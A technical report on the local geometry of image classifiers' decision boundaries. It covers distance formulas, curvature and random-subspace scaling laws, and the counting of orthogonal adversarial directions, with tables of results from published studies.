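# Adversarial subspaces and the local geometry of neural network decision boundaries

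## What a decision boundary is and how it is measured near an input

A classifier assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. The classifiers in this report are mostly neural networks for images. Such a network takes a picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Every possible list of numbers gets a prediction, so the network divides the space of all pictures into regions, and the surface where regions meet is its decision boundary.

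That surface became a subject of research when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that, for every network and image they tested, they could find a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. The boundary must therefore pass very close to ordinary images. Researchers have since measured how close it comes, in how many directions, how it bends, and whether different images and networks share those directions. They use ordinary geometry, but in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where everyday intuition is unreliable.

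### Scores, class regions and the boundary

An image can be treated as a point x with n coordinates, one for each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the measurements come from three collections of images. MNIST contains 28-by-28 grey images of handwritten digits, so n = 784. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks, with three colour values per pixel, so n = 3,072. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually used in a version with 1,000 classes. Networks often take its images as 224-by-224 crops, so n is about 150,000.

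The network computes one score, or logit, for each class, written f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which preserves their order and so doesn't change the prediction. The class region of class i is the set of inputs that the network assigns to i.

For a correct class i and another class j, let F(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) be the logit difference. The network scores i above j where F is positive, and the boundary between the two classes is where F = 0. This is a single equation in the n coordinates of x, so the boundary is a hypersurface, with one dimension fewer than the input space (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*). It is a curve when n = 2 and has 783 dimensions for MNIST, where n = 784. The gradient ∇F, the vector of F's slopes along each coordinate, points in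 the direction in which F rises fastest. At a boundary point, it is perpendicular to the boundary.

Ten classes make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so the boundary between two classes is a small part of the whole boundary. Definitions of this pairwise boundary differ slightly. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) includes every point where classes i and j have equal scores, fᵢ = fⱼ. If three classes score 7, 2 and 2, that definition puts the input on the boundary between the two lower-scoring classes, although no small step there changes the prediction. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) includes only points where the two classes tie for the highest score. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary by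 predicted labels. A point lies on the boundary between i and j if an arbitrarily small step can switch the prediction from one to the other, and the global boundary is the union over all pairs.

The choice of definition does not affect the nearest boundary point. On a straight line from a correctly classified image, the first class to tie with the correct class ties for first place, because no other class has overtaken the correct one yet. Farther along the line, the definitions can give different boundary points.

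### The length of a perturbation

A perturbation r is a list of changes to the pixel values of an input x. It is adversarial if it is small but x + r gets a different prediction from x. The boundary distance is the length of the shortest such r, and it depends on the norm, the rule used to measure length. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.

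The l2 and l-infinity norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has l-infinity length 0.1 and l2 length 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, while turning one black pixel white has length 1 in both. Some papers also average over the pixels. Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, which is a root mean square per pixel and corresponds to an l2 length of about 1.6. Distances from different studies can be compared only after conversions like this.

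Perturbations are also used in training. Natural training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a measure of error, on unmodified images. Adversarial training searches within a fixed radius of each training image for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version on MNIST, continually adding new adversarial examples to the training data, and got test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using only the standard penalty on large weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that this method was not practical at first, because each example required its own computationally intensive optimisation. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues rank adversarial training among the most effective defences,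 though it can take up to fifty times as much computation as natural training. They also warn that training against perturbations measured in one norm may not protect against those measured in another.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose that F is linear, F(x) = w·x + b, so that the boundary is a hyperplane: a line in the plane, a flat sheet in three dimensions. The gradient is then w everywhere. A step r changes F by w·r, and to reach the boundary it must change F by exactly −F(x). Among all steps of length L, the one that lowers F most points straight against w, and it lowers F by L‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the l2 length of w. If F(x) is positive, the shortest step that reaches zero therefore satisfies L‖w‖ = F(x). Allowing for either sign,

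distance = |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the perpendicular step from x to the hyperplane as r = −F(x) w / ‖w‖².

If F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4, then at the point x = (4, 3) the value of F is 12 + 12 − 4 = 20 and the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so the distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. The shortest step to the boundary is (−2.4, −3.2), which lands on (1.6, −0.2), where F = 0. Doubling F raises its value at x to 40 and the gradient's length to 10, so the distance is still 4. A large lead in score alone is therefore no evidence that the boundary is far away. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) likewise distinguishes the margin in the output, which is easy to compute, from the margin in the input, which is not.

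They also give the formula for other norms. For l-infinity, the denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes, here 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 20/7, or about 2.86. Lowering both coordinates by that amount brings F to zero.

If the shortest l2 distance to a flat boundary is 4, the distance at an angle θ from the shortest direction is 4 / cos θ, or 8 at 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, the path runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it.

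When there are several other classes, each has its own hyperplane, and together the hyperplanes enclose x in a polyhedron. The boundary distance is the distance to the nearest face, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, if a class trails the predicted class by 2 and the gradient of that score gap has length 1, its hyperplane is at distance 2, while a class that trails by 6 with a gradient of length 6 has a closer hyperplane, at distance 1.

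### Estimates when the boundary is curved

In a real network the gradient changes from place to place, so the formula gives only an estimate. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses this estimate because the exact distance to a nonlinear surface is intractable, and it keeps the sign of F to mark which side of the boundary a point is on. *Neural Expansion* (2026) shows that the true distance along a single direction is the linear estimate with a remainder added to the score gap in the numerator. The estimate is good when that remainder is small compared with the gap, and can be useless otherwise.

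The formula |F(x)|/‖∇F(x)‖ can be far from the true distance to the boundary. Let F(x) = 25 − x₁² − x₂², so that the boundary is a circle of radius 5. From (4, 0) the formula gives 9/8 = 1.125, and the true distance is 1. From (1, 0) it gives 24/2 = 12, and the true distance is 4. Part of the error comes from the choice of F, since F(x) = 5 − √(x₁² + x₂²) has the same boundary and makes the formula exact from both points.

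DeepFool, the algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on the formula, applies it repeatedly. At each step, it computes the flat-boundary distance from the current point to every rival class, moves to the nearest hyperplane, and repeats if the network's prediction has not changed. It also lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to carry the point across the boundary. The result is not guaranteed to be the shortest perturbation. On the first version of the circle, starting from (1, 0), DeepFool would overshoot in one step and stop with an answer three times too long. A successful attack still gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A linear estimate that has not been checked against the network's prediction is not a bound. From (6, 0), outside the circle, it gives 11/12, which is less than the true distance of 1.

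Some attacks give a tighter upper bound than others. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations had an average l2 length of 20% of the image's length. The slower optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues gave 25%, and the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step, gave 100%. The last figure somewhat overstates the method's weakness, because the same step size had to be large enough to fool 90% of the images, and equal changes to all pixels suit the l-infinity norm better than l2. Still, that attack alone would have put the boundary about five times as far away as DeepFool did. On two ImageNet networks, DeepFool's averages were below 0.3%.

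### Directions, subspaces and curvature

Two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, and a space of n dimensions has room for n mutually orthogonal directions. The span of k such directions is the set of points one can reach from x by combining steps along them, forwards or backwards. It is a k-dimensional linear subspace, centred here on x. An adversarial direction is one along which a small step from x crosses the boundary, and an adversarial subspace is the span of several orthogonal adversarial directions. A small step within this subspace may not cross the boundary, since a backward step along an adversarial direction may lead away from it, and a mixture of two such directions has to be tested separately. Researchers often compare adversarial subspaces with random ones, which they draw without looking at the network.

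The number of adversarial directions depends on the rule for choosing them. With the flat boundary at distance 4, choosing the shortest direction first leaves only one orthogonal direction in the plane, which runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it, so the count is one. Choosing the two orthogonal directions that lie 45 degrees to either side of the shortest gives a count of two, provided that 5.7 is small enough to qualify, because both reach the boundary after 4√2, or about 5.7. Paiton and colleagues use the greedy rule, which takes the shortest direction first and then the shortest at right angles to all earlier ones. Under that rule, finding a second direction means that the boundary bends, that another rival class is near, or that the search missed the true shortest direction.

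Curvature measures the bending. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so smaller circles have higher curvature, and a straight line has zero curvature. At a point on a surface, the plane that contains the perpendicular ∇F and a chosen direction along the surface cuts the surface in a curve. The curvature of that curve at the point is the surface's curvature in that direction. A surface in n dimensions has n − 1 orthogonal main directions at each point, and the curvatures along them are its principal curvatures, which one can compute from the second derivatives of F. On a sphere of radius r, they all equal 1/r. On a pipe of radius r, the principal curvature is 1/r around the pipe and zero along it.

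Whether a boundary counts as flat depends on the distance considered. A surface of curvature 1/r is roughly s²/(2r) away from its tangent plane at a sideways distance s from the point of contact. With r = 10, this gap is 0.05 at s = 1 and 1.25 at s = 5.

If the boundary wraps around x at the point nearest to x, its radius of curvature there cannot be smaller than the distance to x, because otherwise another part of the boundary would be closer. If it bulges towards x, no such limit applies. Papers distinguish the two cases by the sign of the curvature, but swapping the two classes in F flips the sign, so a reported sign is ambiguous unless the paper states its convention. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, are piecewise linear. Their boundaries therefore consist of flat facets, and curvature is meaningful only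 on a scale coarser than the facets, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out.

### Misclassified regions, subspaces and the data manifold

Writers on adversarial inputs switch freely between the terms "region", "subspace" and "manifold", which mean different things. Suppose the network misclassifies a point, with the rival class strictly ahead, so that F is negative there. Because F is continuous, it stays negative throughout some small ball around the point, and a ball extends in all n directions. The region of misclassified points therefore normally has full dimension, which is 784 for MNIST. Full dimension doesn't imply that the region is large, since even a thin sheet of paper is three-dimensional.

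A linear subspace is a flat slice through x that a researcher chooses. If someone finds 25 orthogonal adversarial directions, the slice spanned by those directions has 25 dimensions. Its overlap with the misclassified region has at most 25 dimensions, although the region itself has 784.

The data manifold is the thin, probably curved set on or near which real images are supposed to lie. Handwritten digits vary in slant, thickness and a limited number of other ways, while most lists of 784 pixel values look like static. Unlike the decision boundary, the manifold does not depend on the network. Nobody can specify it exactly for photographs, and finding where F = 0 does not show whether an adversarial image lies on it.

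Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as high-dimensional "pockets" in "the manifold represented by the network", a phrase that conflates at least two of these ideas. A smooth boundary is also a manifold in the mathematical sense, and Paiton and colleagues treat it as one.

### Local measurements and global claims

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call the geometry within a small distance ε of a data sample "local". In practice, measurements cover a limited set of inputs and directions as well as a limited radius. Mickisch and colleagues averaged DeepFool distances over 1,000 randomly picked images, which covers many inputs but only one direction from each. Paiton and colleagues found 50 orthogonal directions, out of a possible 3,072, for each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. The radius is usually small too. The perturbations above have a length of about 1.6,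 while the cube of all valid MNIST images measures 28 from corner to opposite corner.

A common compromise is to choose two directions and colour the plane they span by predicted class. The resulting cross-section is accurate for that plane, but the boundary's appearance depends on the directions chosen. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show cross-sections for the same network in which the boundary is sharply curved, nearly straight, or so distant that it hardly appears.

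A global claim, such as "each class region is a single connected piece" or "the boundary is nearly flat everywhere", covers the whole boundary between every pair of classes, including the parts far from any photograph. A random sample of test images can support a weaker claim about typical images of the same kind. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, current mathematics offers no closed-form description of the class regions that would settle global claims for most networks in use. Lee and colleagues judged it computationally infeasible to verify a property along an entire boundary, because boundaries and input domains are continuous and effectively unbounded.

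## Noise and random subspaces around a single image

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial images close to every image they tried, yet the same networks made few mistakes on ordinary test images. They tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable but dense, "much like the rational numbers". A test set would then almost never contain one, even though one lies near virtually every test image. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

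A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed adversarial examples to the networks' nearly linear behaviour instead. If a network is close to linear around an image, its adversarial inputs fill a broad, connected region on the far side of a nearly flat boundary. Such inputs are then common, and an attacker only has to move the image far enough in roughly the right direction to reach one.

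### Rare pockets or broad regions

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns the rational-number analogy into a classifier that puts a number in the positive class if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational. A number drawn at random is almost never rational, so the classifier practically always gets the sign right, but misclassified numbers lie arbitrarily close to every number. The paper objects that nobody has explained why a deep network would learn such a strange rule.

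A network with continuous scores cannot follow such a rule, because each misclassified point lies in a small ball of misclassified points, whereas no interval consists only of rational numbers. Continuity also means that every correctly classified image has a small ball around it that contains no adversarial inputs. The pocket hypothesis can therefore hold only in a weaker form, in which the misclassified regions near an image are small, thin or scattered.

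The linear explanation rests on simple arithmetic. Let F(x) = w·x + b, and let an attacker change each of the d pixel values by up to 0.1. The most damaging choice moves every value against the sign of its weight, which lowers F by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. If every weight has size 0.01, F falls by 0.78 for the 784 values of an MNIST image and by about 150 for the 150,000 values of an ImageNet crop. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and F typically changes by only 0.028 and 0.39. The chosen perturbation is √d times as effective as the random one, so a linear classifier can withstand random noise and still be fragile. (This comparison holds the size of the weights fixed as images grow. It does not show that larger images are more vulnerable, because the lead in score may grow too.)

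### Slices and noise probes

Some early evidence came from two-dimensional slices of input space through test images, which David Warde-Farley and Goodfellow drew in *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). Goodfellow also covered this work in a Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016). One axis of each slice followed the direction of the fast gradient sign method, the other followed a random direction at right angles to it, and colours marked the predicted class. In a typical slice, the misclassified points filled one side, with a fairly straight edge, as they would if the boundary were flat. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets, but each slice covers only two dimensions.

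Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used random noise to test whether adversarial images are isolated. They tested a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a deep network, on ImageNet. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images by optimising for the smallest distortion that produced a preselected wrong label. They then added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image and to its original. The noise had the same mean as the distortion's pixel changes, and its variance was the variance of those changes multiplied by factors from 1/32 to 32. They drew 100 samples for each image at each noise level.

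Only noise with much higher variance than the adversarial distortion moved the adversarial images completely out of their wrong classes, especially for OverFeat, so these images were not isolated points. The original images were even more stable, as expected, because an optimiser that minimises distortion stops just past the boundary, while the original lies the full length of the distortion away from it. The averages hid large differences between images. For OverFeat, the 100 probes around an image usually either all kept its label or all lost it.

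However, a misclassified region could be thin in a few directions and still pass the noise test. OverFeat's inputs have 146,523 values, so noise as long as the distortion moves an image by only about 1/383 of that length along any one direction. If the region were a slab whose thickness was 1/50 of the distortion's length, and the adversarial image sat near the middle, almost none of this noise would push the image out. Stability under noise does still rule out isolated points and regions that are thin in most directions.

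### The square-root law for a flat boundary

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied what they called semi-random noise. They chose a random m-dimensional subspace through the image and searched it for the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction. With m = 1, this amounts to random noise along a single line, and with m = d, it is an unrestricted attack.

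If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the image, a step v reaches it when v·u = r, where u is the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary. For a step within a subspace S, v·u equals v·Pu, where Pu is the projection of u onto S. The best direction within S is therefore along Pu, where each unit of length brings the image closer to the boundary by ‖Pu‖, so the distance to the boundary within S is r/‖Pu‖.

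The typical length of Pu follows from symmetry. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random unit vector onto the first m coordinate axes. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d and the first m of them add up to m/d on average. ‖Pu‖ is therefore about √(m/d), and

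distance inside S ≈ r √(d/m).

For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072. If the boundary distance is 0.1, the distance inside a random 100-dimensional subspace is about 0.1 × √30.72 = 0.55, and along a single random direction it is about 5.5. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker does, which may still be too small to see.

The figure of 5.5 is a rough scale, because along one random line ‖Pu‖ is the size of a single coordinate of a random unit vector, which varies a great deal. Only about a third of random lines meet the boundary within 5.5. The median distance is about 8.2, and for one line in ten the distance is more than 44. The cube of valid images has a diagonal of 55.

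The variation shrinks as the subspace's dimension grows. Fawzi and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the distance that hold with probability at least 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, where L is the number of classes and δ is a chosen tolerance. They illustrated the bounds with δ = 0.05, which makes the guaranteed probability negative for ten classes. With δ = 0.001 and m = 250, however, the distance lies between 0.85 and 1.22 times r√(d/m) with probability at least 97.8%.

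### How much bending the law tolerates

The search inside a small subspace ends much farther from the image than the nearest boundary point, so a real boundary has more room to bend away. Fawzi and colleagues measured bending by the size of the balls that fit inside the class regions. At each boundary point, they took the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits inside one of the two regions, did the same for the other region, and kept the smaller radius. Their curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary between the two classes. κ agrees with ordinary curvature for a hyperplane or a sphere, but it is also high for two flat sheets that run close together, because no large ball fits between them.

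Their condition is

κ r ≤ (0.2/ζ) (m/d),

where the factor ζ is at least 1 and approaches 1 as m grows. If it holds, the distance inside the subspace is between 0.875 and 1.45 times the flat value, apart from the chance variation described above. In a problem with many classes, the condition applies to each pair of classes separately, and only to rivals whose boundaries are close enough to matter. This exempts the sharp corners where several class regions meet, which occur even in linear classifiers.

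A rough calculation shows where the condition comes from. The search travels about r√(d/m) sideways, and over that distance a surface of curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by about κr²d/(2m). When κrd/m = 0.2, this gap is 0.1r, so under the condition curvature moves the boundary by at most about a tenth of its original distance.

In the CIFAR-10 example with m = 100, the condition requires a radius of curvature of at least 15, even with ζ = 1. If the rival class region is a ball of radius 15 whose surface is 0.1 away from the image, the typical distance to it within a random 100-dimensional subspace is 0.62, close to the 0.55 for a flat boundary. If the ball's radius is less than about 6, a typical subspace misses the ball, so no perturbation within that subspace works, however large. For a single random direction, the condition requires a radius above 1,500, and far more once ζ is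 included, because ζ is large when m = 1.

### Tests on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four networks: LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For 1,000 random images per network, they used a method similar to DeepFool to find the shortest perturbation, with and without restricting it to a random subspace. They then divided the ratio of the two lengths by √(d/m), which should give 1 if the law is exact. The table gives averages and standard deviations for subspaces with 1/4, 1/36 and 1/100 of the dimensions.

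| Network | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/36 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages are very close to 1. The large spread for MNIST is about what a perfectly flat boundary would give, because a hundredth of 784 dimensions is only about eight, and random subspaces that small differ a lot. On ImageNet, chance alone would give a spread of about 0.02, so the extra few hundredths must come from something else, such as curvature, additional rival classes or an imperfect search. Both lengths in each ratio are upper bounds, and errors in them could push the ratio either way.

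The law also held roughly for a subspace that was not quite random. Fawzi and colleagues built it from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The subspace had 228 times fewer dimensions than the image. A combination of these words, too faint to see, changed the network's prediction to "pineapple".

Since κ is hard to estimate in high dimensions, they checked the flatness assumption with slices, this time in the plane of the shortest perturbation and a random direction. The edges were nearly straight except at junctions between classes. In one slice, the curvature was low enough to satisfy their condition even for m = 0.001d. They noted that the curvature in a slice is not κ itself, since each slice shows bending in only one sideways direction.

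The good fit is strong evidence that the boundary near typical test images is flat on average, but it doesn't show that the boundary is flat in every direction. A search in a random subspace moves away from the nearest boundary point in a roughly random sideways direction, along which the curvature is close to the average of all the principal curvatures. Suppose that ten of the 3,071 principal curvatures at a CIFAR-10 boundary point equal 1 and the rest are zero. The average is then about 0.003, a radius of curvature of roughly 300, and the law would fit well even though the boundary bends sharply in ten directions. Positive and negative curvatures can also cancel in the average.

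The fit also applies only at the scale of the experiment. If the shortest perturbations on the VGG networks are about 0.3% of the image's length, close to DeepFool's averages on ImageNet, a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions tests the boundary out to about 3% of that length. The boundary could have any shape farther out, or around inputs unlike the test images, without changing the table.

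A network can have a nearly flat boundary without being linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced ExactLine, which finds where a line crosses from one linear piece of a piecewise-linear network to another. Images and their fast-gradient counterparts lay on different pieces, and lines in the fast-gradient direction crossed more pieces than random lines did. The paper argues that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does refute the strict version, in which one linear function describes the network all the way from the image to its adversarial counterpart. But the square-root law depends only on the boundary's shape, and a boundary made of many facets can still be close to flat if neighbouring facets meet at shallow angles.

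### Success rates under other norms

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues measured how often an attack succeeded when the perturbation's length could not exceed a fixed budget ε. They used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps to raise the loss and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget. For each image they drew a new random subspace for the attack, either from all possible directions or by choosing at random which pixel values could change. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST and two residual networks, ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet.

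On ImageNet, where they attacked 10,000 validation images, success dropped sharply only when the subspace had less than about a tenth of the dimensions. Smaller subspaces needed larger budgets, in a predictable way. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against

ε (m/d)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

the curves for different subspace sizes nearly coincided. Here p is the norm that limits the perturbation. For l2, q is 2 and the exponent is 1/2, which agrees with the square-root law. For l-infinity, q is 1, and the cost of a restriction is much steeper: an attacker confined to 1% of the pixel values needs 100 times the budget instead of ten times.

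The difference between the norms also follows from a flat boundary. The l-infinity distance has the sum of the absolute slopes in its denominator. If an attacker may change only a random m of the d pixel values, that sum shrinks on average to a fraction m/d of its full value, so the distance grows by a factor of about d/m. The rule holds less well for the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Its denominator is the largest slope among the permitted values, which depends on whether the random subset includes the steepest pixel.

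Godfrey and colleagues had to tune the attack's step size to the number of dimensions, because with some standard settings the perturbation never used its full budget. Without this tuning, the effect of a weak attack could have been mistaken for a property of the boundary. Their curves start well above zero because they also count images that the network misclassified before any attack, which for ResNet50 were about 27% of the validation images. The study adds a second norm and larger samples to the evidence of Fawzi and colleagues. However, its curves pool thousands of images, so they give less information about the boundary around any single image.

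The results also bear on a rival explanation, which attributes vulnerability to high-dimensional geometry alone, because most of a region's volume can lie close to its surface in many dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues took one analysis of this kind, by Shafahi and colleagues, to predict that attack success depends on the budget and not on the size of the subspace, under both l2 and l-infinity. They found this prediction hard to reconcile with their data but did not consider it refuted, since the analysis relied on a chain of inequalities that other approximations might change.

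*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) varied the resolution of the images instead of restricting the attacker, using data sets built to isolate the effect of resolution. On VegSeed, one of these sets, the mean squared change per pixel in untargeted attacks fell from 0.000667 at a resolution of 64 to 0.0000432 at 400. If these are the side lengths of square images, the larger ones have 39 times as many pixels, so the total l2 length of the perturbation rose by a factor of about 1.6 while the length of the image rose by a factor of about 6. The boundary therefore came closer relative to the length of the image. The paper attributes this to a curse of dimensionality, although it found that real images violate the assumptions of the usual impossibility theorems, because each class occupies a small part of the space.

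### When a small subspace is enough

Some attackers can query a network but cannot compute its gradients, and searching only a few dimensions reduces the number of queries they need. One such attack, SimBA, changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values of the about 150,000 in an ImageNet input and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) worked out conditions under which such a small subspace is enough for an attack to succeed.

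Their central idea is the adversarially viable subspace. A subspace is viable at level α if, for most inputs, the projection of the unit gradient onto it has length at least α. For those inputs, an attacker restricted to the subspace keeps at least a fraction α of the best possible rate of progress. For a random m-dimensional subspace, α is close to √(m/d), as in the flat case. A subspace at right angles to the gradient has α = 0.

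For a linear classifier, the fraction of inputs that an attack with budget ε can flip is at least the fraction that lie within αε of the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues give an example with data from a standard Gaussian distribution and a hyperplane through the origin. With d = 10,000, a typical input has length 100. A random subspace of √d = 100 dimensions has α of about 0.1, so a perturbation of length 10 can flip any input within distance 1 of the hyperplane, or about 68% of the inputs on one side.

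They extended the result to curved boundaries, provided the gradient is large enough and changes slowly enough. The guarantee then covers only inputs whose linear estimate of the boundary distance is below αε/2, and only up to a maximum budget. This maximum is necessary because a small subspace can miss a ball completely, as in the CIFAR-10 example above.

For a LeNet trained to tell the digits 0 and 8 apart, the measured success of attacks in random subspaces stayed above the lower bound derived by Dohmatob and colleagues. Their theory covers only two-class problems, and they said they could not yet extend it to fully trained networks, except in the "lazy" regime, in which training barely changes the weights. The theory therefore makes it plausible that low-dimensional attacks succeed on ordinary networks, but does not prove it.

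An earlier version of the paper, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), also contains a result that looks much stronger. If a class region is a ball of radius 1 and its inputs are spread evenly through the volume, a step of length ε in any fixed direction takes at least a fraction 1 − exp(−ε²d/8) of them outside. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this is about 98%. So many inputs leave the ball because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies just under its surface, which puts them extremely close to the boundary at the start. Random directions are no more efficient here than before. Photographs are not spread evenly through their class regions, so the result does not apply to them directly.

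Attackers can also choose the subspace instead of drawing it at random. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) restricted attacks to smooth patterns made of the lowest spatial frequencies. Keeping the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each side leaves a sixteenth of the dimensions. A random subspace of that size captures only a small part of the direction to the nearest boundary, so it would require perturbations four times as long as the shortest. Searches in the low-frequency subspace consistently found perturbations nearly as short as the shortest, although success fell once the subspace became very small. If the boundary is roughly flat, the distance to it inside any subspace is r/‖Pu‖, so ‖Pu‖ must be close to 1 here, which means that the direction to the nearest boundary lies mostly in the low-frequency subspace.

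## Counting orthogonal adversarial directions

Warde-Farley and Goodfellow's slices showed misclassified inputs filling two dimensions near an image. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how many dimensions such inputs fill in total. They were interested in transfer, where an adversarial input made for one model also fools another. Transfer lets an attacker train a substitute model, compute perturbations on it and use them against a model whose weights are secret. Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that two models' adversarial inputs are more likely to overlap if each model's inputs fill more dimensions.

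They counted orthogonal perturbations that each change the prediction without exceeding a fixed length ε.

### The gradient-aligned construction

Their most successful method, the Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace (GAAS), starts from the gradient g of the loss at the image. If the loss is nearly linear, a perturbation r raises it by about g·r. If the loss must rise by γ before the prediction changes, GAAS looks for as many orthogonal perturbations as possible with length at most ε and g·r at least γ.

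GAAS spreads its orthogonal directions evenly around the gradient g, like the three edges at a corner of a cube around the cube's diagonal. The directions are all equally effective, though less effective than the gradient. If the search started with the most effective perturbation, which is along g, it would find only one direction, as the greedy rule does at a flat boundary.

If k orthogonal unit vectors in d dimensions each have a cosine of at least α > 0 with g, the largest possible k is min(d, ⌊1/α²⌋).

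The upper limit follows from the Pythagorean theorem. Let u be the unit vector along g. Its components along the k orthogonal vectors are the cosines of its angles with them, and the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, the squared length of u. Each square is at least α², so kα² ≤ 1.

To reach the limit, let z be the vector with 1/√k in each of the first k coordinates and zero elsewhere. It has length 1 and a cosine of 1/√k with each of the first k coordinate axes. Rotation preserves angles, so rotating z onto g turns these axes into k orthogonal directions that each have a cosine of 1/√k with g. This cosine is at least α whenever k is at most 1/α². For example, four orthogonal directions can each lie at 60 degrees to the gradient, and 25 can each lie at 78.5 degrees.

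A perturbation of length ε with cosine α raises the loss by εα‖g‖. Setting this equal to γ gives

α = γ / (ε‖g‖), and so k = ε²‖g‖² / γ², rounded down and capped at d.

The paper gives the inverse, α = ε‖g‖/γ, and also states that the count rises with γ and falls with ε. The count cannot fall as ε grows, because any perturbation allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) states the bound correctly. The error may not have affected the experiments, because when the required γ was unknown, Tramèr and colleagues tried several values, tested the resulting perturbations on the network and kept the value that gave the most successes.

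### The count for a flat boundary

If the boundary is a hyperplane at distance r from the image, a perturbation of length ε reaches it when its cosine with the shortest direction is at least r/ε. The lemma then gives

k = (ε/r)², rounded down and capped at d.

If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance 1, a budget of 5 allows exactly 25 orthogonal adversarial directions, each of which reaches the boundary after a step of length 5. For the same boundary, doubling the budget to 10 quadruples the count to 100, and a budget of 28 raises it to 784, the number of dimensions in an MNIST image.

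The abstract of the 2017 paper reports that adversarial examples span a subspace of about 25 dimensions, without mentioning a budget. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) also repeats the figure without a budget. The figure is the average number of orthogonal perturbations, each of length at most 5, that transferred between two particular MNIST networks. Its match with the flat example above is a coincidence. A different budget would have given a different number, so it isn't a fixed property of either network.

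### Counts on trained models

Tramèr and colleagues also tried other ways of finding orthogonal perturbations. The table gives the average number of perturbations per input that fooled the source model, on which they were computed, and the number that also fooled a separate target model.

| Models | Search | Fooled the source | Also fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Second-order | 1.00 | 0.95 |
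| Fully connected, MNIST | Convex optimisation | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | GAAS | 44.28 | 24.87 |
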